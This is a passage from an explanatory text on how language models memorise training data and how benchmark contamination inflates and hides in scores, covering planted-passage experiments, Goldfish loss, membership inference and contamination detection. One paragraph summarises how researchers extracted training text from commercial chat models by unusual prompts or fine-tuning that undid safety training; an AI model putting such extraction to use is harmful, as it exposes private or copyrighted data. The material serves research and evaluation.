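If a model's storage is limited, memorising particular texts might leave less room for general patterns. Morris and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained models on ordinary text. The models stored details of their dataset until their capacity was full. With still larger datasets, they memorised fewer such details and began to generalise.

Memorisation is difficult to separate from generalisation in ordinary text, because nobody knows how well a model that had generalised perfectly would predict the text. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial grammar. A model that had learned the grammar's rules perfectly would need 14.51 fewer bits to encode a sequence than one that had learned nothing about them. If a model saves more than that on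 sequences from its training data, it must have memorised which sequences occurred.

Memorisation in Pythia starts early in training, whereas in older machine learning it was a late effect of training for too long. Eichin and colleagues found that by step 10,000, the 1-billion-parameter model correctly predicted more than 80 per cent of the tokens in passages it would eventually memorise. Its score on a grammar test first levelled off at about the same step, so much of its memorisation happened while it was still learning basic grammar, or even earlier.

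That timing does not show whether memorisation helps or harms a model's abilities. Experiments that change the amount of memorisation are more informative. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method that increases memorisation by a chosen amount. With this method, GPT-2 Small became more accurate on questions seen in training and stayed about as accurate on unseen questions.

In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced memorisation by fine-tuning Pythia models on text that the models had generated without a prompt. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the number of ordinary text passages they could extract fell from about 540 to 34, and the number of code passages roughly halved. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, rose by about 2.5 points. The 1-billion-parameter model lost nearly all its extractable text at the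 same learning rate, but its benchmark scores rose briefly and then declined.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, got a similar result without further training. They switched off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL, which combine information from different positions in the text, choosing heads that the model did not need for predicting Wikipedia articles. The number of passages it could recite fell from 5,540 to 473, while its perplexity on other Wikipedia articles improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Switching off the same number of heads at random reduced recitation even further, but raised perplexity to 146.82. Damaging a model can therefore easily reduce memorisation, so a reduction means little without a test of the model's other abilities.

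These experiments suggest that a model can lose much of its ability to recite text without becoming less capable. It still has to store facts that it could not work out from a general rule, such as the capital of France, but it does not have to store the wording of any article that mentions them.

It is also unclear how much of the text the models really lost, since a single wrong token is enough to stop greedy extraction. Alemohammad and colleagues have the better evidence, because the probability of the original continuations fell too. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested only greedy decoding. After their change, GPT-2 XL still favoured its top token much more strongly on memorised passages than on others, so some of the passages it no longer reproduced might reappear with repeated sampling.

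## Tracking memorisation during a training run

A developer can test every checkpoint for memorisation, but the results are hard to interpret without knowing when and how often the model saw a passage. Researchers therefore choose passages that do not already occur in the training data, randomly assign each one a number of copies, and insert the copies at recorded points in the run. Some passages get zero copies, which shows how well the model predicts such text without having trained on it. Because the assignment is random, any difference between passages with different numbers of copies that is larger than random variation comes from the copies.

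In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted book excerpts, invented biographies, chat logs and other texts in the training data, each between 0 and 256 times. They first removed 7,540 documents that matched these texts. They then inserted each passage whole between two ordinary documents, so that it looked like any other training text. Together, the copies made up 0.08 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus. Each model has a twin trained the same way without the planted passages.

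### Ten experiments in one run

Training a model from scratch for every question about memorisation is expensive, so Bordt and Pawelczyk conducted ten experiments during the 210-billion-token run described earlier. These included tests of memorisation, new facts, arithmetic and hidden trigger phrases. The experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens in total, or 1.8 per cent of the data. On 10,000 questions that the experiments did not use, the model scored 55.15 per cent, compared with 55.51 per cent for the original OLMo 2 at the same stage.

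The experiments might still have influenced one another. To check, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a checkpoint of the original model and trained it for 100 steps with one experiment's material making up about 1 per cent of the text. They found no significant changes in the outcomes of the other experiments. They could not run this check for the experiment with deleted sequences, because the checkpoint had already trained on those sequences.

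The canary experiment added a canary to the end of everyday conversations. Each canary consisted of random tokens, rare tokens or the tokens to which the original OLMo 2 assigned the lowest probability at that point. The canaries were 1, 8 or 32 tokens long, and each conversation appeared 1, 4 or 16 times in training. This produced 29 groups of 4,000 conversations, including some without canaries. About 35,000 more conversations were held out of training for comparison. The measure of memorisation was how well a tester could tell the training conversations from the held-out ones.

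Rare tokens were the easiest to detect, followed by unlikely tokens and then random ones. For a rare token, increasing the copies of the conversation from one to 16 doubled the measured risk, and longer canaries generally raised it too. Unlikely and random tokens leaked significantly only at 16 copies, so a developer who planted only random tokens a few times could wrongly conclude that the model was memorising nothing. However, rare tokens had an advantage because all 4,000 conversations in a group shared the same one, so the model saw that token thousands of times even when it saw each conversation once.

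Bordt and Pawelczyk also used tests during the run to adjust the training data. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to certain facts from four invented texts. It inserted more paraphrases of the texts when the probability was below target and fewer when it was above. By the end, the model had trained on roughly 6.5 million tokens of paraphrases for each text and answered 25 per cent of questions about the texts correctly.

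### Copies and the size of the corpus

Memorisation depends more on a passage's share of the training data than on the number of copies alone. Wei and colleagues planted the same passages in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and trained 8-billion-parameter models on both. In the larger corpus, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every test. Increasing model size had the opposite effect, with the 8-billion-parameter model memorising passages after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model.

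Von Arx and Dieudonné found a similar effect of repetition in their 3-billion-parameter models, which were trained on excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, repeated between 1 and 128 times. In the normally trained model, extraction rose with the number of copies, though each further copy added less. The models also reproduced the beginnings of excerpts much more readily than stretches from random positions, so testing only one position can give a misleading result.

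How much personal information an attacker can recover also depends on what they already know. When the 100-billion-token corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who knew most of the biography could use Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model to pick out a missing detail from a list of candidates with almost 100 per cent accuracy. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse.

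### A loss function that skips tokens

The developers of Apertus tried to prevent memorisation during pretraining. They used a version of the "Goldfish loss", which leaves some tokens out of the calculation:

loss = −(G1 ln p1 + G2 ln p2 + … + GN ln pN) / (G1 + G2 + … + GN)

G is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other. In the earlier four-token example, skipping the last token would lower the loss from 1.15 to 0.77. More importantly, the model would not be trained to predict that token, although it would still use it as context when predicting the tokens that follow.

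Hernández-Cano and colleagues used the 50 preceding tokens to decide whether to skip a token, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. If the choice were random each time, the model could learn a token from one copy that it had missed in another. A hash function turns the 50 tokens into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens, and the program skips the next token if the number falls in the lowest 2 per cent of possible values. A 500-token passage has about ten gaps. If the model had an even chance of guessing each missing token from its general knowledge, it would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts.

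To test the method, they inserted Gutenberg passages into the training data up to 128 times, then gave the finished models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the models' next 500 tokens with the original. Their main measure, Rouge-L, finds the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the original. When the 70-billion-parameter model generated the most probable token at each step, the average was 0.178 for passages absent from its training data and 0.188 for those repeated 128 times, a difference of about five tokens in 500.

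The model often got stuck in loops when it always chose the most probable token (greedy decoding), which could have produced low scores even if it had memorised the text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random sampling, which gave varied text, and the scores were still only 0.175 and 0.180. The 128 copies did affect the model, which looped noticeably less under greedy decoding on passages it had seen often.

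The exceptions were 22 of the 10,672 planted passages, which scored at least 0.7. All were from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These texts also appear many times elsewhere in the training data, often with different line breaks. Changing any of the preceding 50 tokens changes the hash, so the model can learn a token from one version that is skipped in another. The method is therefore weakest for text that exists in many slightly different versions.

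It is hard to tell how much of the low recitation in Apertus is due to the loss function, because no version of Apertus was trained without it. The planted passages were also diluted. If 128 copies are spread evenly over 9 trillion tokens, there are about 1.4 per 100 billion, compared with up to 256 in Hubble. The model also trained on at least 3 trillion more tokens after the last planted passage, which gave it time to forget.

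The team also trained smaller models on 83 billion tokens, with and without the Goldfish loss, and these provide better evidence for the method. Models trained with the ordinary loss reproduced passages that appeared often in the training data. Models trained with the Goldfish loss reproduced very little, although the 8-billion-parameter model still reproduced slightly more of the passages that were repeated most often. Benchmark scores were similar under both methods.

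The Goldfish loss aims to prevent recitation, but this doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning private facts. When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, an attacker could still obtain personal details from them. When the biographies were repeated many times, an attacker who knew only a person's name could obtain more from the larger model trained on paraphrases than from the model trained on exact copies.

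### Early and late passages

Apertus was trained on one set of Gutenberg passages during the first 9 trillion tokens and on another between 9 and 12 trillion. Among the most strongly memorised 5 per cent, the earlier passages had higher memorisation scores, in some tests by up to 50 tokens in 500. This suggests that models memorise text more strongly when it appears early in training, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that the two sets may differ in complexity.

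Most other evidence suggests the opposite. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models, each with the planted passages included only in a particular half or quarter of the run. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When all the copies appeared in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run. Tests of intermediate checkpoints showed that a model can memorise passages and then forget them if they do not appear again.

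Bordt and Pawelczyk observed the same process on a smaller scale. At nine points in the run, they replaced a whole batch with one that the original OLMo 2 was never trained on. The model's loss on such a batch dropped sharply, reached its lowest point about 25 steps later, and then gradually rose back towards the original model's loss.

They also tested a kind of hidden watermark. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and they added a little random noise to these numbers for some of the training text. Later, they checked whether shifting the numbers slightly in the direction of that noise affected the model's loss more than chance would explain. They could detect later watermarks more reliably than earlier ones.

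The pattern also appears in models without planted text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that Pythia and OLMo models assign to training texts with the order of those texts in training. Later texts tended to get higher probabilities. This correlation usually survived fine-tuning. In all but six of the more than 40 derived models tested, chance would produce such a strong correlation at most once in 100 million times.

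The evidence that models are most likely to remember late passages is much stronger, because the Hubble runs deliberately varied the timing, whereas the Apertus result compares different texts. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training, but this protects only the finished model. A project that publishes intermediate checkpoints may release one that can still recite the text. Developers also often save their best material for the end of pretraining, when the model is most likely to remember it.

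### Memorisation in Pythia, and attempts to forecast it

Eichin and colleagues started with passages that the finished Pythia models could reproduce verbatim and looked back at how the models had learned them. They separated passages with more than five copies in the training data from those with five or fewer, and compared each group with passages that were about as common but not memorised. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on the frequent passages fell below that of their comparison group after 256 steps, and the loss on the rarer passages did so after 1,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. Most of the measures settled by about step 20,000, and Eichin and colleagues think later training mainly maintains and refines what the model has already memorised.

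The early date for the rarer passages may be misleading. If copies are spread at random, a passage with five copies has only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the first 1 per cent of training, so the model would not have seen most of these passages by step 1,000. The early gap probably has another cause, such as near-copies or wording that is easy to predict. Planted passages avoid this problem because the researcher knows when each copy appeared.

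Eichin and colleagues also found that training on other text tended to raise the loss on the frequently repeated passages but had little effect on the rarer memorised ones. This would explain why a model retains some passages only if they are repeated during training but keeps others after very few copies.

A developer would ideally know early in a run which passages the finished model will memorise. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) tried to forecast this for Pythia by checking which passages an early checkpoint or a smaller model could already recite. Two measures describe the quality of such a forecast:

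precision = correctly flagged passages / all flagged passages

recall = correctly flagged passages / all passages the finished model memorises

Suppose the finished model has memorised 1,000 passages, and an early checkpoint has memorised 320, including 300 of those 1,000. Using the checkpoint to predict what the finished model memorises then gives a precision of 94 per cent but a recall of only 30 per cent.

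The real forecasts had the same weakness. Precision was high throughout, but recall was low unless the checkpoint or smaller model had used much of the full run's computation. In forecasts for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the finished 6.9-billion-parameter model had better recall than the earliest checkpoint tested. An early checkpoint that recites a private document is therefore a warning, but a developer cannot conclude much from one that doesn't.

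Eichin and colleagues identified memorised passages more accurately by combining a passage's loss with measures of how it responds to training updates. At step 10,000 of the 1-billion-parameter model, their method classified 90.6 per cent of passages correctly, compared with 84.4 per cent using the loss alone. But they tested only 128 passages, half of them memorised. If a method were right 90 per cent of the time for both kinds of passage, and the model had memorised 1 per cent of 10,000 passages, the method would flag 90 of the 100 memorised passages and 990 others, so only about 8 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

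Forecasting works better for fine-tuning, because a trained base model already exists. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) measured how well the base model predicted each passage and how much a single training step on that passage lowered the loss. It used these and similar measures to rank a million passages by risk of memorisation. For Pythia 1.4B, the top 1 per cent contained 94.6 per cent of the web passages that the model later memorised, but only 7.2 per cent of the memorised passages from chatbot conversations.

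### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means guessing whether a model was trained on a particular text. In the simplest version, the tester calculates the model's loss on the text and guesses that the text was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. This can work even when the model cannot recite the text, and it matters to authors who want to know whether a company used their work.

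The method is weak for text that a model saw only once, because differences in how predictable texts are affect the loss far more than one reading does. Suppose the loss varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one reading leaves it 0.01 lower at the end of training. If a tester picks one text the model has seen and one it hasn't, the seen text will have the lower loss only about 50.6 per cent of the time.

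In Bordt and Pawelczyk's run, the loss could not be used to tell which ordinary conversations the model had seen once. Adding a single rare token to the conversations made this easier to tell, and the noise watermark worked best. But someone has to add these marks before training, so they can't help an author whose unmarked book is already in the data. In Hubble, membership inference became easier as the number of copies of a text increased.

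Testing many texts together also helps. In the example above, the average loss would be 0.01 lower on 100,000 texts the model had seen than on 100,000 it had not, with a standard error of about 0.002. That difference is clear, although it can't be detected from any single text. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that results for individual texts were noisy but the trend over many texts was clear. They could reduce the noise further by comparing the model with an independent one, which corrects for texts that are easy for any model.

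The comparison texts have to be similar to the training texts, however. If the training texts are older, a tester may only be detecting the difference in age. Hubble avoids this problem because the passages included in its training data were selected at random.

### Text extracted from released models

If a model recites a text at length, we can be much more confident that it has memorised it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe work by Nasr and colleagues that extracted training text from commercial models despite their safety training. An unusual kind of prompt was enough to extract text from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fine-tuning on a small dataset made GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat behave like base models again and reveal thousands of training examples. Filtering a model's answers can block known passages but leaves the memorised text in the weights.

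Books are a particular concern because a model may recite long copyrighted passages. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, can recite parts of *The Da Vinci Code*. Models may memorise famous books more mainly because more copies and quotations of them appear online. When Wei and colleagues planted passages from popular and unpopular Gutenberg books equally often in the training data, the 1-billion-parameter model memorised both about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter model memorised the popular ones only slightly better.

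Wei and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still uncertain whether US copyright law allows companies to train models on protected works as "fair use", and that pending court cases would decide. They suggested that courts could consider how much a model memorises instead of giving one answer for all training. The choice of memorisation test could then affect a court's decision. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, had a measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages planted four times in its training data than on unseen passages, but a test of verbatim recitation showed a difference only at 16 copies.

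## Test questions in the training data

A model can memorise test questions, as it can passages from books. If a benchmark score rises during training, the model may have become more capable, or it may have seen more of the test questions. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, exact or reworded, in the training data. It often happens by accident, because people post benchmarks online. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks quickly spread to code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of later training data.

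### From the same question to the same subject

How much a model can gain depends on what the training data contain. Suppose a benchmark asks, "Three pens cost $2. How much do 12 pens cost?"

| Form of contamination | What the training data contain | What the model could pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The question in a list of exercises | The wording, but not the answer |
| Question with answer | The question followed by "$8" | The answer |
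| Reworded | "Three pens are $2. What would a dozen cost?", with the answer | The answer, if the model connects the two wordings |
| Translated | The question and answer in German | The answer, if the model connects the two languages |
| Same source | The textbook chapter that the question comes from | The method, and possibly the answer |

*Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test questions from superficially altered ones, and notes that translated questions are harder to detect because they share few words with the original. Answers can also reach a model in pieces. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), deleting every exact copy of a question still leaves fragments of solutions, online discussions and text written by other models.

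When the training data includes the source of a test question, that source may or may not contain the answer. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, supplies the passage with each question, so a model gains little from having seen the passage in training. But if a benchmark asks for a bug fix that programmers published years ago, the source contains the full solution.

Training on the same kind of task as a benchmark is not contamination. Many benchmarks come with separate training questions that developers can legitimately use. It is less clear how to treat text that a developer chose because it resembles a benchmark. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, ranked web documents by how closely their word frequencies matched those of seven commonsense and science benchmarks. They then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on text from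 the best-matching fifth. In one comparison with training on randomly chosen documents, this raised the average score on the seven benchmarks by 4.13 points but barely changed the average on four other benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues then removed every document that shared a 13-word sequence with the benchmarks, selected documents again and trained a new model. The new model kept 3.40 points of the gain, so copied questions explain little of it. The model really was better at the seven benchmarks, but its score overstated its general ability.

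### How much contamination raises scores

Researchers measure the effect of contamination by adding known amounts of test material to the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this with MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set. Each model then wrote out solutions, and a program checked the final answers. Models trained on up to ten copies scored about the same as uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum.

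The gains vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the wording of the problems or only the numbers. The contaminated models had memorised solutions without learning how to solve the problems. However, models this small solve almost no competition problems even after normal training, so the experiment was very unlikely to detect any mathematics that contamination also taught them.

The loss on the test solutions was more sensitive than the score. With only one copy of the test in the training data, almost every model reached a lower loss than the fitted curve predicted for clean training with unlimited computing power. Developers who track progress by bits per byte of the correct answer may therefore see a misleading improvement from a single copy of the test, even if the ordinary score does not change.

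The number of copies means little without the size of the training data. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so:

share of the training data = copies × 1.4 million / (20 × number of parameters)

For the largest model, 100 copies come to 140 million of 6.88 billion tokens, or about 2 per cent.

| Training run | Tokens | Share taken up by 100 copies |
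|---|---|---|
| 34-million-parameter model | 0.68 billion | 21% |
| 344-million-parameter model | 6.88 billion | 2% |
| Main stage of Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | 0.002% |

The test set would have to appear about 85,000 times to make up 2 per cent of Olmo 3's main training stage, and no web crawl is likely to contain that many copies. Fewer copies could still affect a large model's score, because larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions. They can also solve some of the problems without help, which may make it easier for them to use a half-remembered solution. The jump at 100 copies therefore cannot be used to predict what number of copies, or what share of the data, would have the same effect on a large model.

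Diluting the copies with new text weakened their effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as many tokens, the loss on the test solutions fell for uncontaminated models and rose for heavily contaminated ones. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems had a similar effect, lowering the test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and raising it for those that had seen more. In most cases the fine-tuned models also got better at predicting solutions to renumbered problems, so they were probably learning some mathematics while forgetting the test. A developer who saw only the worse test result could easily conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the model.

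The 1.5-billion-parameter model used for ten experiments in one training run gives a more realistic estimate of the effect of contamination. Bordt and Pawelczyk added benchmark questions and their correct answers to its training data, where they made up 106 million of the 210 billion tokens, or 0.05 per cent. Questions that appeared four times raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and those that appeared 144 times raised it by 19. An earlier study found larger effects in a training run of similar length relative to model size. Tests during the run confirmed that the 1.5-billion-parameter model forgot much of the contamination.

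Contamination thus had a visible effect at a much smaller share of the data than in the MATH experiment, probably in part because of the type of question. In a multiple-choice test, contamination only has to make the correct option slightly more probable than the others, whereas a model reciting a solution of several hundred tokens has to get nearly every token right.

Reworded questions may matter more for larger models than the MATH results suggest. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1 per cent of its pretraining data for passages with the same meaning as test questions, and found them at a rate of about 4 in 10,000. The study then fine-tuned Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on data containing, at the same rate, artificial duplicates of some questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points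 on MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the data.

With heavier contamination, exact and reworded duplicates of test questions both raised MuSR scores by about 20 points, and the gain was just as large on questions that had not been duplicated. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, exact duplicates raised scores by 17 points on the duplicated questions and 9 points on the rest. Reworded duplicates raised scores by 2 points on the duplicated questions and 7 points on the rest.

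The models must have learned something that carries over from one MuSR question to another, perhaps how the questions are usually built. Whether that counts as contamination or learning depends on what the score is meant to measure. It would be real progress if the goal were to solve MuSR-style puzzles, but developers use MuSR as a sign of general reasoning.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the test questions in the training data. In a common version, a program lists every sequence of 13 consecutive words in a question and searches the training data for each one. A 20-word question contains eight such sequences. All eight include the tenth word, so replacing that one word with a synonym makes the search miss the question. A question with fewer than 13 words cannot match unless the program includes some of the surrounding text.

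Kim and colleagues searched samples of up to a million documents from four web corpora in this way. For nine of 12 benchmarks, fewer than 0.3 per cent of the questions had a match in any sample. The highest figure was 11.25 per cent, for BoolQ in the FineWeb-Edu corpus. A match with a BoolQ passage does not reveal the answer, so the search can exaggerate contamination as well as miss it. The full corpora are much larger than the samples and may contain more matches.

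Published contamination rates vary widely. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites an evaluation of GPT-3 that flagged over 90 per cent of the examples in some benchmarks, and another of Llama 2 that found significant contamination in over 16 per cent of MMLU. A reader cannot tell which model had the worse contamination without knowing how long a match had to be and whether it had to include the answer.

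Developers use the same searches to filter their data before training. When the dataset is small, they can compare it with test questions more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. That is a manageable five million or so pairs. Comparing every document in a multi-trillion-token corpus with every test question by meaning takes far more computation. The comparison left out the reference answers, so it could have missed a training task that contained a solution but not the question.

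### Comparing clean and overlapping questions

Finding a question in the training data does not show that it raised the score. A tester can check this by comparing the model's results on questions with and without a match. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, did so for a 1-billion-parameter model, using a method adapted from Meta's Llama models. They searched the training data for sequences of 13 tokens from each question and calculated what share of the question's tokens belonged to a match. They then formed four overlapping groups of questions and compared each group's average score with the overall average:

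z = (group average − overall average) / standard error for a random group of that size

They would conclude that contamination had raised the score only if z was above 2 or below −2 in all four groups. One benchmark met this condition, the reading test DROP, which had an overall average of 82.3.

| Share of the question's tokens with a match | Questions | Average score | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 5,904 | 81.1 | −2.53 |
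| 20% or more | 3,632 | 84.2 | 3.23 |
| Under 80% | 6,576 | 80.8 | −3.25 |
| 80% or more | 2,960 | 85.5 | 4.85 |

The average score on the cleanest questions was 1.2 points below the overall average, which is a rough estimate of the inflation. The result was no longer significant when Wang and colleagues required matches of 20 tokens.

Even the 13-token result may be weaker than it looks, because DROP questions that share a passage are not independent. If the standard error tripled, as it roughly did in Miller's example, all four z values would fall between −2 and 2. Questions with a match may also be easier for other reasons, such as having passages about well-known subjects.

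The comparison's more basic weakness is its assumption that contamination helps only with questions in the training data. On MuSR, contamination raised scores on seen and unseen questions by the same amount, about 20 points, so a tester comparing the two groups would have missed the inflation.

### Testing a model without its training data

Outsiders usually have to look for signs of contamination in the model itself. One method uses the order of the questions. If a model has trained on a benchmark's file, it may assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in other orders. The tester joins the questions into one text, calculates the probability the model assigns to it, and repeats this for, say, 999 random orders. If the model has never seen the file and the published order is itself random, the published order has a one in 1,000 chance of scoring highest.

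This test can detect contamination even when no single question stands out. It misses questions that were scattered across different web pages or shuffled before training. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can give a false alarm if the published file groups similar questions together, because one question then helps the model predict the next.

Other methods use the probabilities of individual tokens. The simplest is the loss test used in membership inference. A refinement called Min-K% averages the log probabilities of only the least likely tokens. Ordinary text nearly always contains a few surprising words, so a question without any may have been memorised. For example, if the two least likely tokens in a ten-token question have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, their average log probability is −4.3. If the model had memorised the question, the probabilities might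 be 0.3 and 0.4, with an average log probability of −1.1.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that Min-K% detects exact copies well but reworded ones less well. It concludes that no single method detects every kind of contamination.

Such methods have done poorly outside controlled experiments. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested three of them on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, most of them already post-trained. According to *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), only 201 of the 335 audits (60 per cent) gave the right answer. The paper attributes such failures to two problems. Sometimes the supposedly clean comparison questions differ from the benchmark in content, so the test detects that difference instead of contamination. In other cases the benchmark has too few questions to reveal a small effect. A negative result is informative only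 if the tester can show that the method would have found contamination if there had been any.

### Rewriting the questions

Testers can also rewrite the questions, as in the MATH experiment, and see whether the score falls. This works even when testers can see only the model's answers. But the new version may be harder than the original, so testers have to give both versions to models known to be uncontaminated and check whether the suspect model's score falls much more than theirs. Rewriting fails to detect contamination that helps with a whole type of question, because a model that has learned how a benchmark's questions are constructed will do well on the new versions too.

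Sampling answers more randomly can expose memorised solutions without rewriting the test questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that switching from greedy decoding to random sampling roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by up to a factor of 40. Scores fell most on problems with long solutions. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it will recite a 100-token solution 37 per cent of the time but a 400-token solution only 2 per cent of the time. A model that can solve the problem often has several ways to reach the answer, so one unusual word is less likely to make it fail. If the training data contains enough copies of a solution, though, the model may become so certain of every token that random sampling no longer exposes the memorisation.

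*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) instead asks a model the same question in separate sessions, assuming that a memorised solution will be the same each time while real reasoning will vary. This assumption is doubtful for models whose post-training has made their answers more uniform, because they could give nearly identical solutions to a problem they have never seen.

For programming tasks, the tester can compare the model's code with the official solution. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, found very little similarity between models' successful solutions and the official ones, which makes word-for-word recall unlikely. The paper acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination. A model might remember which file to change, or a requirement missing from the task description, and still write the code itself.

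### Why reasoning models are harder to check

Detection is especially difficult for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated models and tested whether ten methods could detect it. They randomly chose half the questions in each of six science and mathematics benchmarks and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them, using solutions written by a stronger model. The model's average score was 8.8 points higher than after the same training without the test questions.

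Detection worked fairly well at this stage. Wang and colleagues measured how often a method gave a higher score to a random question from the training half than to a random question from the other half. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The loss test scored 75 per cent, and a method that compares the model with a reference model scored 89 per cent.

They then applied reinforcement learning on other, clean questions. The loss test fell to 61 per cent and the reference method to 80. In a longer run of 156 steps, the loss test and similar methods performed close to chance. Most of the benefit of contamination remained, and the model still scored 5.0 points higher than one that had received clean training throughout.

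Further fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination in the same way, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect. Wang and colleagues traced it to "clipping", a common safeguard in reinforcement learning that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. Without clipping, the loss test's score fell by 2 points instead of 14.

Their explanation is that a contaminated model is already confident in its correct answers to the half of the benchmark it has seen. Its correct answers to the unseen half are less probable and vary more, so they have more room to improve. Clipping reduces the influence of the most unusual successes, so training depends more on typical ones. The model's confidence on unseen questions then catches up, which removes the difference that the detection methods depend on.

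Contamination at the end of training was even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on test questions with chains of thought. The average score rose from 48.4 to 60.1 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 59.8 to 69.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Nearly all the detection methods performed close to chance, because the models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen, which left little difference between seen and unseen questions to detect.

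These experiments imitate a developer who cheats during post-training, so they do not show how well the methods find questions that entered the pretraining data by accident. But almost every commercial model goes through reinforcement learning after pretraining, and that may hide accidental contamination too. A developer can avoid this problem by testing the base model, which outsiders often cannot do.

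### Keeping future tests clean

Because contamination is hard to find afterwards, benchmark makers try to prevent it. Some put a marker string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every file of a benchmark so that developers can delete any document containing it from their training data. If a finished model can produce the code, it has probably trained on the files. The method works only if developers do the filtering, and it fails when someone copies a question to a forum without the code, so a model that cannot produce the code may still have seen the questions.

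Testers can also use questions written after the model's training cutoff. SWE-rebench, for example, keeps adding recent software tasks so that testers can choose ones newer than a given model. A new question may still resemble an old one, and a lower score on recent questions may only mean that they are harder. The advantage is also temporary, as it is when testers measure loss on recent text. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore recommends that an audit record the time between a benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff.

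Private tests stay useful longer than public ones. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI has experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. This is expensive, and outsiders cannot check the private tasks for mistakes. Private tasks can also overlap with public text if their writers borrow from existing problems. A company that tests another company's model over the internet has to send that company the questions and trust it not to train on them. Secrecy also does not stop developers from tuning a model to a private test by running it repeatedly.

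### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of how well models program, had many of these problems. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a checked selection of 500 tasks from an older benchmark. Each task comes from a problem report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The reports, fixes and tests had been public for some time, so a model could have trained on them.

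Early evidence came from asking models where a bug was without showing them the code. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave two Claude models only the text of each report and asked which files the fix would change. They compared the results with BeetleBox, a collection of reports from other popular projects, and with recent tasks from SWE-rebench. The results for Claude 3.5 were:

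| Tasks | Named every changed file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% |

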